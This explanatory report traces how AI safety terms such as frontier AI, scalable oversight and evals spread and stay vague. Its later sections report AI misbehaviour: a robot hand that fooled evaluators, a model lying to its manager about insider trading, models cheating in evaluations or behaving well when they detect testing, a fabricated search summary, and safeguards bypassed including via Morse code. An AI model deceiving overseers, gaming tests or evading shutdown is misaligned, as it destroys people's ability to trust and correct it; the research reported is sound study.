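# How terms of art spread through AI safety, and what their vagueness costs

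## What makes a term vague, and how terms travel

Broadly defined, AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. Like most fields, it has terms of art, words with a special meaning for insiders. Over the past few years, several of these terms have moved from research papers and internet forums into company policies, government papers and laws, often with a changed or unstated meaning. If a company says "We evaluate our models and have guardrails in place", a regulator and an engineer could both agree with the sentence but understand it quite differently.

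Many practices would make that sentence true. "Evaluate" may mean having staff run a new model once through a public set of exam questions, measuring only whether customers like the answers, having a contractor provoke the model for an afternoon, or giving outside specialists several weeks to try to get the model to help with a weapon. "Guardrails" may mean a filter on the model's outputs, training that makes it refuse some requests, a clause in the terms of service, or a rule that lets the board stop a release. These practices can be paired in sixteen ways, so sixteen companies could honestly sign the sentence without any two doing the same thing. Companies could also differ in when they test, whether they test the models they use only in-house, and what they do if the result is bad.

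### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. The stock example is "bat", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts with "bald", a word with one meaning but no sharp boundary. "AI security" is ambiguous. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field of that name, some people use it for protecting AI systems from cyberattack and others for how advanced AI affects national security. Asking the speaker which meaning they intend resolves the ambiguity. The same agenda finds two senses of "control", the general problem of steering AI systems and a specific set of "guardrails" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board). The second sense relies on "guardrails", which is also unclear.

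A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. "Frontier AI" has many. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) applied it to highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. One of their examples was a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon. A model that gives a biology student slightly better help than a search engine does is a borderline case, and asking which meaning the speaker intends will not settle whether it counts. Someone has to draw a line. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that it was unclear where to draw it and that their definition was too imprecise for regulation, but they suggested using the amount of computing power used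 in training as a rough first line.

A statement can also use clear words and still leave out what the hearer needs, which is called underspecification. The encyclopedia's example is a person with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". In AI safety the usual case is a promise to test. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its safety policy in 2023, it promised not to release models in its third risk class if expert red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its failures, found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which a company could keep even if it found a catastrophic flaw and released the model anyway. The stronger promise still contains a vague word, "meaningful".

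In everyday speech, people tend to use "ambiguity" for ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification alike. The American policy of "strategic ambiguity" on Taiwan, for instance, is mostly a refusal to specify. Some linguists also use "vagueness" for what this report calls underspecification. The distinction matters because a glossary can fix an ambiguous term, and sometimes a vague one, but it can't fix a promise that leaves out who will do the testing and when.

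One phrase can have several of these problems at once. A 2023 forum post of advice for people who talk to policymakers, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, used "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given moment. By that definition, GPT-4 would stop being frontier AI once a much stronger successor appeared. The post noted that Anderljung and colleagues defined the term differently, so that a future model could be dangerous enough to qualify while lagging well behind its rivals. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes models at the edge of capability in specialised domains, along with agents and physical robots built on them, and sets no threshold for size or computing power. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones. A leading system for predicting how virulent a pathogen will be therefore falls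 outside their definition but arguably inside the 2026 one.

Most comments about definitions on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came from people confused by "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence", though others liked the finer distinctions.

### Essentially contested concepts

Some disputes over a word persist despite every attempt to resolve them. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that using certain concepts, such as art and democracy, inevitably involves disputes about their proper use.

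Gallie explained this with an invented championship. The teams play something like skittles, continuously, with no points or judges, and "the champions" are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, another on swerve. Each has supporters who call it the true champions and try to win over the rest. For a concept to work like this, he held, it must praise some achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and it must be open to change in ways nobody can predict. Each side must also know that others use the word differently, and must have some understanding of their criteria. People use such a concept, he wrote, "both aggressively and defensively".

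Gallie then raised an objection to his own account. The supporters may be muddled, and fast bowling and straight bowling may be two games that happen to share a name. He thought this was a fair challenge. He answered that the contest is genuine if all the teams learned to play by imitating the same exemplar, a team or tradition they all accept as showing how the game should be played, and have since weighted its features differently.

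"AI safety" is a candidate for a contested concept in Gallie's sense. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the broad account, on which any research that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. It opposes reserving the name for catastrophic risks from future systems, and also opposes treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes one shared concept with rival conceptions, as with justice. It is less clear that the term passes Gallie's exemplar test. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety side to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and treats AI ethics as the product of a separate intellectual tradition, with shared vocabulary but different motives and scope. If that history is right, the two camps may never have had a common exemplar, and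 "AI safety" is closer to an ambiguous term than to a contested concept. The same doubt applies to "AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds several of Gallie's features in "intelligence" but does not decide whether there is a shared exemplar.

When a term is contested, defining it means taking a side. *What Is AI Safety?* openly asks which concept of safety would be best to have, and argues for a broad one partly because work on bias, misinformation and privacy then counts as continuous with the rest of the field. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues instead for a boundary between safety and alignment, because developers who treat a system as safe once it does what they intended have not asked whether it does harm. "Responsible scaling" is the most likely of the terms that matter most here to attract disputes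 of this kind, since "responsible" is already a word of praise.

### The usual route

A term in this field typically starts in a research paper or a forum post. A company then puts it into a policy document, officials repeat it in a government paper, and a legislature may write it into a statute. The coiner introduces the term, an amplifier carries it to a wider audience, and an adopter writes it into a document of its own. An amplifier can come decades after the coiner. Burden et al. (2023) write in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a technological "singularity" in the 1950s, but the word gained traction only with a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge.

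The term "frontier AI" spread within a few months. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues introduced their subject as "what we term 'frontier AI' models". That same month, the White House used the term in a document on companies' safety promises, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. By the autumn, the officials behind a British summit and a parallel G7 process were describing the rise of frontier AI as a turning point in history, according to EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest*. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) called for people to reject the phrase.

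The stages were hardly separate in this case, because some of the people who coined the term in the paper worked for companies that adopted it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Law also influences the terms researchers choose. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's draft AI Act already used it.

A few organizations appear in most of these histories. ARC Evals began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and tested what AI models could do on their own. It then became a separate nonprofit, now called METR, which still works with companies and governments. In September 2026 METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before that model's release, and eight days later it posted its president's written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents. METR relies mainly on donations, refuses them from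 employees of frontier AI companies, and lists the AI Security Institute, a British government body, among its supporters.

The companies that matter most are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Governments are involved mainly through two summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a set of safety commitments, which had 16 signatories according to Longterm Wiki's *Responsible Scaling Policies*.

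Whoever coins a term gets to frame the problem and supply the first definition. METR, then called ARC Evals, sought wide adoption for its idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It pitched the idea both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

The forum post on terminology describes how amplifiers gain a hearing. "Frontier" is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, because it echoes Kennedy's "New Frontier", whereas "superintelligence" sounds like science fiction. The post also mentions drawbacks. Industry has settled on "frontier", so a speaker who uses it may seem friendlier to industry, and one person associated the word with colonial expansion. *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, lists policy implications of the frontier metaphor, including the suggestion of a wild space with little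 organised oversight.

Those who adopt an existing term don't have to invent a concept, and they borrow some of the coiner's standing. Governments also get a label for whatever they want to regulate. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, separates definitions meant for building the technology from those meant for studying its effects and those meant for regulating it. Officials who borrow a researcher's term may therefore get a definition written for a different purpose. In many countries, courts would then interpret the term by its ordinary meaning, even if the experts meant something else.

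### Tracing a term, and what tracing cannot show

The evidence for who took a term from whom consists of dated first uses, citations, and shared authors or advisers. Dates are the easiest to collect, but they can mislead. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a statement of which model capabilities it could handle safely, on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published its page explaining such policies a week later. Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework, though the dates alone would suggest that Anthropic coined the phrase. ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting with several parties. A footnote on its page pointed to discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator, by the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and by Anthropic, so others were already using the term in public when its coiner published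 an explanation.

Acknowledgements can reveal more than citations about how a term spreads. ARC Evals thanked Paul Christiano for much of the intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with "framing and language". Karnofsky also appears in the acknowledgements of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Painter is the METR president who testified to the Senate in 2026. The posts that amplified the term are also dated. On the forum LessWrong, elifland's index page *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) lists one sharing the ARC Evals page on 28 September and another titled "RSPs are pauses done right" on 14 October.

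None of this proves influence by itself. Jacobin's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) reports that people were calling AI models "frontier AI" as early as 2018, so the term was available, but this doesn't show that anyone behind the 2023 paper had seen it. "Frontier" is an old metaphor for technology (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, took its name from it), and two people could easily choose it independently. Shared authorship is also weak evidence. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that being listed as an author implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by the author's employer, so having an OpenAI author does not make the paper's definition OpenAI's.

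The record of who coined and used a term is also less reliable than it looks. People repeat claims about who coined a term without checking them. The forum post credits the funder Open Philanthropy with introducing "transformative AI", but its author admits in the same footnote to not having checked. Web pages also change after people have read them. ARC Evals revised its page on responsible scaling policies a month after publication, partly because readers worried that it made such policies sound like a substitute for regulation, so the current text differs slightly from what the first readers saw. Searching for a phrase also misses documents that use a different one. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* notes that other AI companies issued documents of the same type under various names, which a search for "responsible scaling" alone would miss.

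## Scalable oversight: supervising work that people cannot easily check

The change in meaning of "scalable oversight" is fairly well documented, since most people who use the term define it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem concerned goals that are "too expensive to be frequently evaluated during training". The abstract uses the name "scalable supervision", but most of the paper uses "scalable oversight".

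"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put a stray phone aside, because the phone probably belongs to someone. It could check by asking the staff whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask often. Ideally, the designers would reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns from those signals may hide the mess under the rug.

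Amodei and colleagues proposed ways to train systems with less feedback. Their main proposal was a variant of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. In this variant, the system sees its reward on only a few of its attempts, though its final score counts all of them. It has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the harder-to-obtain judgment, and when they stop doing so. For a first experiment, they suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple balancing task and seeing whether the system still learned nearly as fast. All of these methods assume that someone can recognise good work when they take the time to look. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) gave almost the same definition to a wider audience that month.

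### From costly feedback to outmatched supervisors

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) starts from designers' limited resources, as the 2016 paper did, but adds a second difficulty. For AGI, it describes scalable oversight as "no longer an issue of data efficiency or human effort but of safety", because people would eventually be unable to tell whether the system was deceiving them.

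*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight by this second difficulty, as the problem of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant ...". It cites the 2016 paper for the idea. Two of its Anthropic co-authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, had also co-written that paper, so the new definition didn't come from outsiders misreading the term.

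The two problems differ in whether more time would solve them. If the supervisor had unlimited time, the cleaning robot could ask about every object it picked up, and its problem would disappear. But someone with no medical training could study a model's diagnosis all week and still not know whether it was right. Amodei and colleagues wanted to get more out of a few good judgments, while Bowman and colleagues wanted to improve the judgments themselves, probably with help from AI. Bowman's group also wanted methods that would keep working when a model was deliberately misleading its supervisors. The 2016 paper had set aside scenarios about superintelligent agents as unnecessary for a productive discussion.

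### The sandwiching experiment

No AI system in 2022 broadly outperformed people, so Bowman and colleagues needed a stand-in for one. They took up Ajeya Cotra's proposal, called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who judge the results only at the end. For example, non-clinicians might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or opening a medical book.

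The experiment itself was simpler. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the specialists. The two multiple-choice tasks were MMLU, a collection of exam questions that go up to professional level, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. These stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of an Anthropic chat model and a different 100 without it.

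| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Specialists (MMLU) or untimed readers (QuALITY), published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

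People working with the model used fairly simple tricks to beat its best solo result by about ten percentage points on both tasks. On the exam questions, they asked the model whether each answer option was true or false, restarting the chat each time to expose inconsistencies. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up.

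The result is encouraging, but there are several reasons to discount it. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group because these two had beaten the model without help, scoring 84% and 89%. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but dropping the strongest participants makes it harder to see cases where the model's help adds nothing. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system could count on. They were also overconfident. When the pooled answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Some participants accepted false claims that the model made confidently. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use.

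The QuALITY task also fits the 2016 definition better than the 2022 one. Any fluent, college-educated reader could answer its questions given another 20 minutes, so the obstacle was time. Only the MMLU task had questions that people lacked the knowledge to answer.

Later surveys kept both difficulties under the term. *AI Alignment* (2023) uses "scalable oversight" to cover both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what AI systems do. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines the phrase as the ability to supervise models effectively "given limited resources and bandwidth", and then discusses systems that may be superhuman.

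### A problem, a family of methods and a product

People now use "scalable oversight" for at least three kinds of thing. The most common is still a research problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, is about how to give AI systems accurate training feedback on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

Others use the term for methods that might solve the problem. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, called scalable oversight a "class of strategies" that use AI to help people evaluate AI. If a model writes a whole codebase, reviewers will miss subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a suspicious line, a person can check that line fairly easily. To measure whether this helps, Leike proposed planting a flaw in some of a model's answers, showing each evaluator either the original or the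 flawed version, and comparing how often people find the flaw with and without an assistant. In an earlier study of summaries, people found more flaws when they had model-written critiques. Leike admitted that it is hard to know when to trust the assistant once its own work is too difficult to check.

In debate, another of these methods, two copies of a model argue over an answer, each looking for flaws in the other's case, and a person judges. Bowman and colleagues counted debate as a technique for scalable oversight. They also counted recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to evaluate an AI system and then use further assistants to evaluate those. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by contrast, lists "Scalable Oversight" and recursive reward modelling as separate techniques, even though the first term, as Bowman and colleagues used it, includes the second.

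*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the term "amplified oversight", which Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, treat as a synonym for scalable oversight. The aim is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. This definition is more exact than most, and it covers only the difficulty of judging the work. Shah and colleagues deal with the expense of watching everything under "monitoring", where a system that is inexpensive to run checks all outputs and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive one. But their summary of the strategy also refers to "monitoring with efficient and scalable oversight", where "scalable" seems to mean something closer to affordable.

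The economists Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris came to the term "scalable oversight" from mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for people (or here, AI systems) whose aims are hidden. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), they describe it as an ambition to have "weak but trusted monitors" shape what stronger systems may do and what they are rewarded for. In their model, the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1. The human wants the strong AI's action a to match θ, and loses (a − θ)² if it doesn't. Left alone, the strong AI picks θ + b, where b is its bias. A weak AI monitor knows b but can't see θ, and has its own bias w.

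If the monitor can only approve the strong AI or replace its action with a default of 1/2, the human loses b² under approval and an average of 1/12 under the default. If the monitor can set rewards instead, it adds a reward of −2(b − w)a. This replaces the strong AI's bias with the monitor's, so the strong AI picks θ + w and the human loses w². An intermediate arrangement lets the monitor choose a range of permitted actions. Which arrangement is best for the human depends on both biases. When the monitor has a bias of 0.1 and the strong AI is either unbiased or has a bias of 0.3, the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues imply that approval is best if the chance of a biased strong AI is below about 9%, setting rewards is best above about 12%, and a permitted range is best in between. They also construct a restricted menu of rewards that gets the human the ideal action even from a biased monitor,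 as long as the designer knows a limit on the monitor's bias.

In this model, the human decides what powers the monitor has but never looks at an output, whereas the whole difficulty in the 2016 example was how to use a person's occasional answers.

"Scalable oversight" can also describe what a product offers. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, gave a talk called *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025). Schwettmann said that oversight had classically meant checking whether training made a model match human judgments, and asked what it would mean to "scalably oversee" a whole system already in use. Part of the answer was Transluce's tool Docent. A user gives it a large set of transcripts and a loose description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and it produces a detailed rubric for deciding whether the behaviour is present.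 Transluce also trains AI agents to search for situations that set off rare failures. One agent found a way to get a model to encourage a simulated depressed user to self-harm.

These tools look useful, but "scalable" means something different when applied to them. A tool that gets through a million transcripts is scalable in the everyday sense, even if it only finds behaviour that any attentive reader would recognise. Bowman and colleagues were asking about cases that an attentive reader would misjudge. Schwettmann suggested giving the rubrics to human experts in sensitive areas, which helps as long as the experts can judge the rubrics.

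### The robot hand

A well-known training failure shows how much the definition matters. In an experiment OpenAI described in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal, and the system used these choices to learn what they wanted. This worked well for a simulated backflip, which took about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time. But a robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

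By the 2022 definition, this was not a failure of scalable oversight, because the robot was not better than its supervisors at grasping things, and any of them could have seen the trick from another angle. The 2016 definition is harder to apply. "Looks like a grasp on this camera" was an easily checked stand-in for "is a grasp", and Amodei and colleagues worried about that kind of gap, but a better view wasn't too hard to provide, as the white lines showed. By Google DeepMind's standard, the feedback fell short of what amplified oversight aims for, because a supervisor who understood why the hand was where it was would have marked the clip down. However, Shah and colleagues were mainly concerned with models more capable than their overseers, which this one wasn't.

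*Deceptive failures short of full catastrophe*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposed the term "camouflage" for cases where training rewards a model for behaviour that gives people a false impression. A reader asked how this differed from a failure of scalable oversight. The post's author answered that the two overlap a lot, but that the robot hand example was only an oversight failure, because the problem wasn't oversight "failing to scale to superhuman". Someone conceded the point in a reply, saying they would have called the hand a scalable oversight failure but now thought "camouflage failure" was better.

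The discussion then turned to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which uses the phrase more broadly. It includes cases where people can't give accurate enough feedback, where the system fools them, and where they could give correct feedback with enough effort but not at scale. Under that usage the robot hand does count, because it fooled the evaluators. The post's author still thought the narrower usage was slightly better, but wasn't sure it was worth trying to get people to change.

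The label made no difference to repairing the robot. It matters more if someone cites the robot's hand as evidence that people are losing the ability to supervise AI. The hand is evidence of an older and easier problem, which is that people can reward the wrong thing when they can't see clearly what the robot is doing.

### "Human oversight" in law

The phrase has reached governments, mostly through research. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who helped oversee the sandwiching experiment, explained "Scalable Oversight" to US lawmakers in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website. Britain's AI Security Institute is more directly involved, having hosted some of the work on prover-estimator debate and supported Bergemann and colleagues with a grant. Neither the statement nor the grant makes the phrase government policy or binds a company to anything.

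Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "human oversight", a term that sounds similar to scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), summarise it as requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. They add that the Act doesn't specify well how much understanding this takes. That makes the requirement underspecified in the previous section's sense.

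Article 14 requires the overseer to be a person. In much of the research on scalable oversight, AI does a large share of the overseeing, and Shah and colleagues say that their approach to sufficiently powerful systems doesn't rely purely on human overseers. A system could therefore have either kind of oversight without the other. A caseworker who understands a benefits program's weaknesses and reviews all of its decisions provides human oversight that won't scale. The monitor that Bergemann and colleagues modelled might scale well even if no person understood the system. An official who knows the Act could easily take "we are working on scalable oversight" to mean that a company is finding ways for its staff to supervise more.

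### What the looseness has cost

The vagueness seems to have done little harm so far, and mostly to researchers. One problem is that some papers misdescribe the term's history. The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues was about limited amounts of human oversight, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits it with asking how to supervise systems whose abilities may exceed the evaluator's. Bodkin and colleagues similarly cite it early in their paper for the worry that AI output will go beyond human comprehension, though they describe it correctly in a later section.

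The slip matters a little more for Bodkin and colleagues because they are writing about the volume of AI output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity to overwhelm reviewers long before experts stop being able to understand it. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to that much output. Yet "scalable oversight" first referred to a similar problem, too much work for the available human attention, though the 2016 paper was about feedback during training and not code review. That problem is easier to overlook now that the phrase mostly suggests superhuman systems.

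Another complaint is that the phrase covers too much. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes the argument that scalable oversight is little more than the question of how to make superhuman AI obey people, a topic so wide that ordinary work on AI capabilities could pass for safety research. The paper lists this among "dubious" intuitive arguments for and against the field, so it isn't a considered verdict. Still, better feedback makes a model more useful as well as safer, and a funder can't tell from the label alone which of the two a project is for.

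Still, researchers usually define the phrase within a paragraph or two, and a reader who disagrees with the definition can still follow the experiment. Little has depended on the phrase outside research. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production, so companies have had little to claim credit for. The definition would matter more if a developer told a regulator or customer that it had scalable oversight in place. The regulator or customer would need to ask whether this meant that the system uses few enough resources to run on everything, or that it gets the right answer where people would get it wrong, and how the developer had tested that.

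## Evals and red teaming: what counts as testing a model

A developer that had to back up such a claim would probably point to its evals. "Eval" has long been machine-learning shorthand for evaluation. Thomas Broadley, then on the staff of ARC Evals, defined evaluations broadly in a set of slides as "any kind of test of an AI model", or of a system that contains one. By that definition, giving a model an exam and counting how often it recites copyrighted text are both evals. During 2023, several groups began using the word in narrower senses, which differed between groups.

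### From exam scores to dangerous capabilities

ARC Evals used "evaluation" for attempts to find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes of ARC Evals said that most other groups were building cheap, automated tests. Her group spent months probing particular models to see whether anyone could induce one, "including via fine tuning" (further training on a narrow task), to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

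The testers wrote a program that let the model run commands on a server, gave the model tools for using the internet, and fine-tuned it to use them. They then set it subtasks, such as writing a phishing message, or renting a new server and starting a copy of itself there. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did badly. While trying to improve its own tool program, it searched a file, found nothing, and made up a summary of the matches.

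OpenAI used the word for something more routine. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also released software called OpenAI Evals, whose instructions define an eval as "a task used to evaluate the quality of a system's behavior". According to the launch announcement, *GPT-4*, the company used the software to find shortcomings and to catch regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. The payments company Stripe used it to measure the accuracy of a documentation tool. One sample eval was a set of ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong.

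OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the parent of ARC Evals, early access to GPT-4 to check whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources. The testers called this an eval, but OpenAI's documentation counted it as part of the company's "expert red teaming efforts". The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4, although the question they had set out to answer included what fine-tuning could bring out. ARC did run its eval on GPT-4, but in a weaker form than Barnes had described.

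*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) brought the ARC Evals usage to a wider audience. Its 21 authors, who included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, separated "dangerous capability evaluations", which measure what a model could do, from "alignment evaluations", which measure whether it is inclined to do harm. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, manipulation and weapons acquisition, and wanted the results to inform decisions about training, release and security. Companies later wrote evals into their safety policies as triggers for stronger protections. At Google DeepMind, for example, Shah and colleagues describe setting a capability threshold and matching it to a measurable score.

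The British government set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) uses "evaluations" to mean assessing an advanced system's capabilities. The methods include question sets, red teaming, tests of AI agents, and uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model's help to what they can do with existing tools such as web search.

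AISI's own examples went beyond its definition. In one, researchers asked a model for career advice for invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. The model was able to recommend diplomacy in both cases, so this was a test of what it tends to do.

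### What a good result shows

People now use "eval" for tests of capability, tendency, safeguards and product quality. A reassuring result means something different for each.

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw the ability out. If the capability is dangerous, a low score is the good result, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that fails to write a working attack, for example, might succeed with more imaginative testers. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. As partial remedies, Barnes suggested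 fine-tuning the model, which makes it hard for the model to hide an ability, and correcting its mistakes by hand to see how close it came to succeeding.

High scores are firmer evidence, but they can mislead when a model cheats, because cheating at a task doesn't show that the model can do it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found frontier models cheating in its evaluations.

Tests of tendency (or "propensity") ask whether a model does harmful things it could avoid. Apollo Research built one for the Bletchley summit. It put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, then pressured it and gave it an illegal tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. Good behavior would have shown only that the model behaves well in this situation. Shevlane and colleagues worried that results might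 not carry over to other situations. For example, a model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. A model could also behave well because it can tell it is being tested.

Barnes had left tendencies out of the argument for the time being, because the models of early 2023 seemed safe only in that they couldn't do much damage. That reason no longer applies once capability tests show that a model could do serious damage.

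A safeguards test asks whether a model's protections keep people from using a dangerous capability. If the attackers fail, the test shows that the protections withstood those attackers, given their skills and time. AISI and the company Faculty AI got past one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods. Google DeepMind gives its own attackers advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections, because real attackers may put in more effort. Testers still miss things. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. A good safeguards result also provides little reassurance if someone steals the model and removes the protections.

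Safeguards can also distort a capability test, because a model that refuses to answer chemistry questions scores as badly as one that knows no chemistry. AISI (2024), published that May, dealt with this by recording separately whether a model complied with a harmful request, whether its answer was correct, and whether it completed the task.

Product tests, like Stripe's, measure whether a system does what its users want. OpenAI recommends them to developers who need to know how a new model version will affect their product. A high score is a good result, but it has little bearing on how dangerous the model is. If anything, a model that does better at customers' programming tasks is probably also better at attacking software. So "The model did very well on our evals" could be good news for customers or a reason to delay the release.

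### An invented example

Suppose a company promises to add protections before release if its model can complete at least 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 20% by itself, and 45% when testers give it tools to run commands and look things up. The company tells a regulator, "We ran the eval and it passed." The company never specified which test its promise referred to, so whether the statement is true depends on whether "the eval" means testing the model with or without tools.

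The number of attempts also matters. If the model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Below the 40% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, one try | 20% | Yes |
| No tools, two tries | 36% | Yes |
| No tools, three tries | 49% | No |
| Tools, one try | 45% | No |

The rows for two and three tries are upper estimates for a model with this average. If it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 20% no matter how many tries it gets.

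The company could also dispute the 45%. With 100 tasks, the standard error of that score is about five percentage points, so the true rate might well be under 40%. Companies and researchers often leave out the standard error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

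If the threshold is supposed to reflect what a criminal could do, the company should count the score with tools, since a criminal can write the same kind of program. The score without tools is still useful for a fair comparison with an older model that the company tested the same way. Shevlane and colleagues recommended studying models both with and without such additions.

A gap this large is plausible. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, cites work by METR on certain agent tasks where the method used to draw out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, made much more difference than the model version. According to the audit, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

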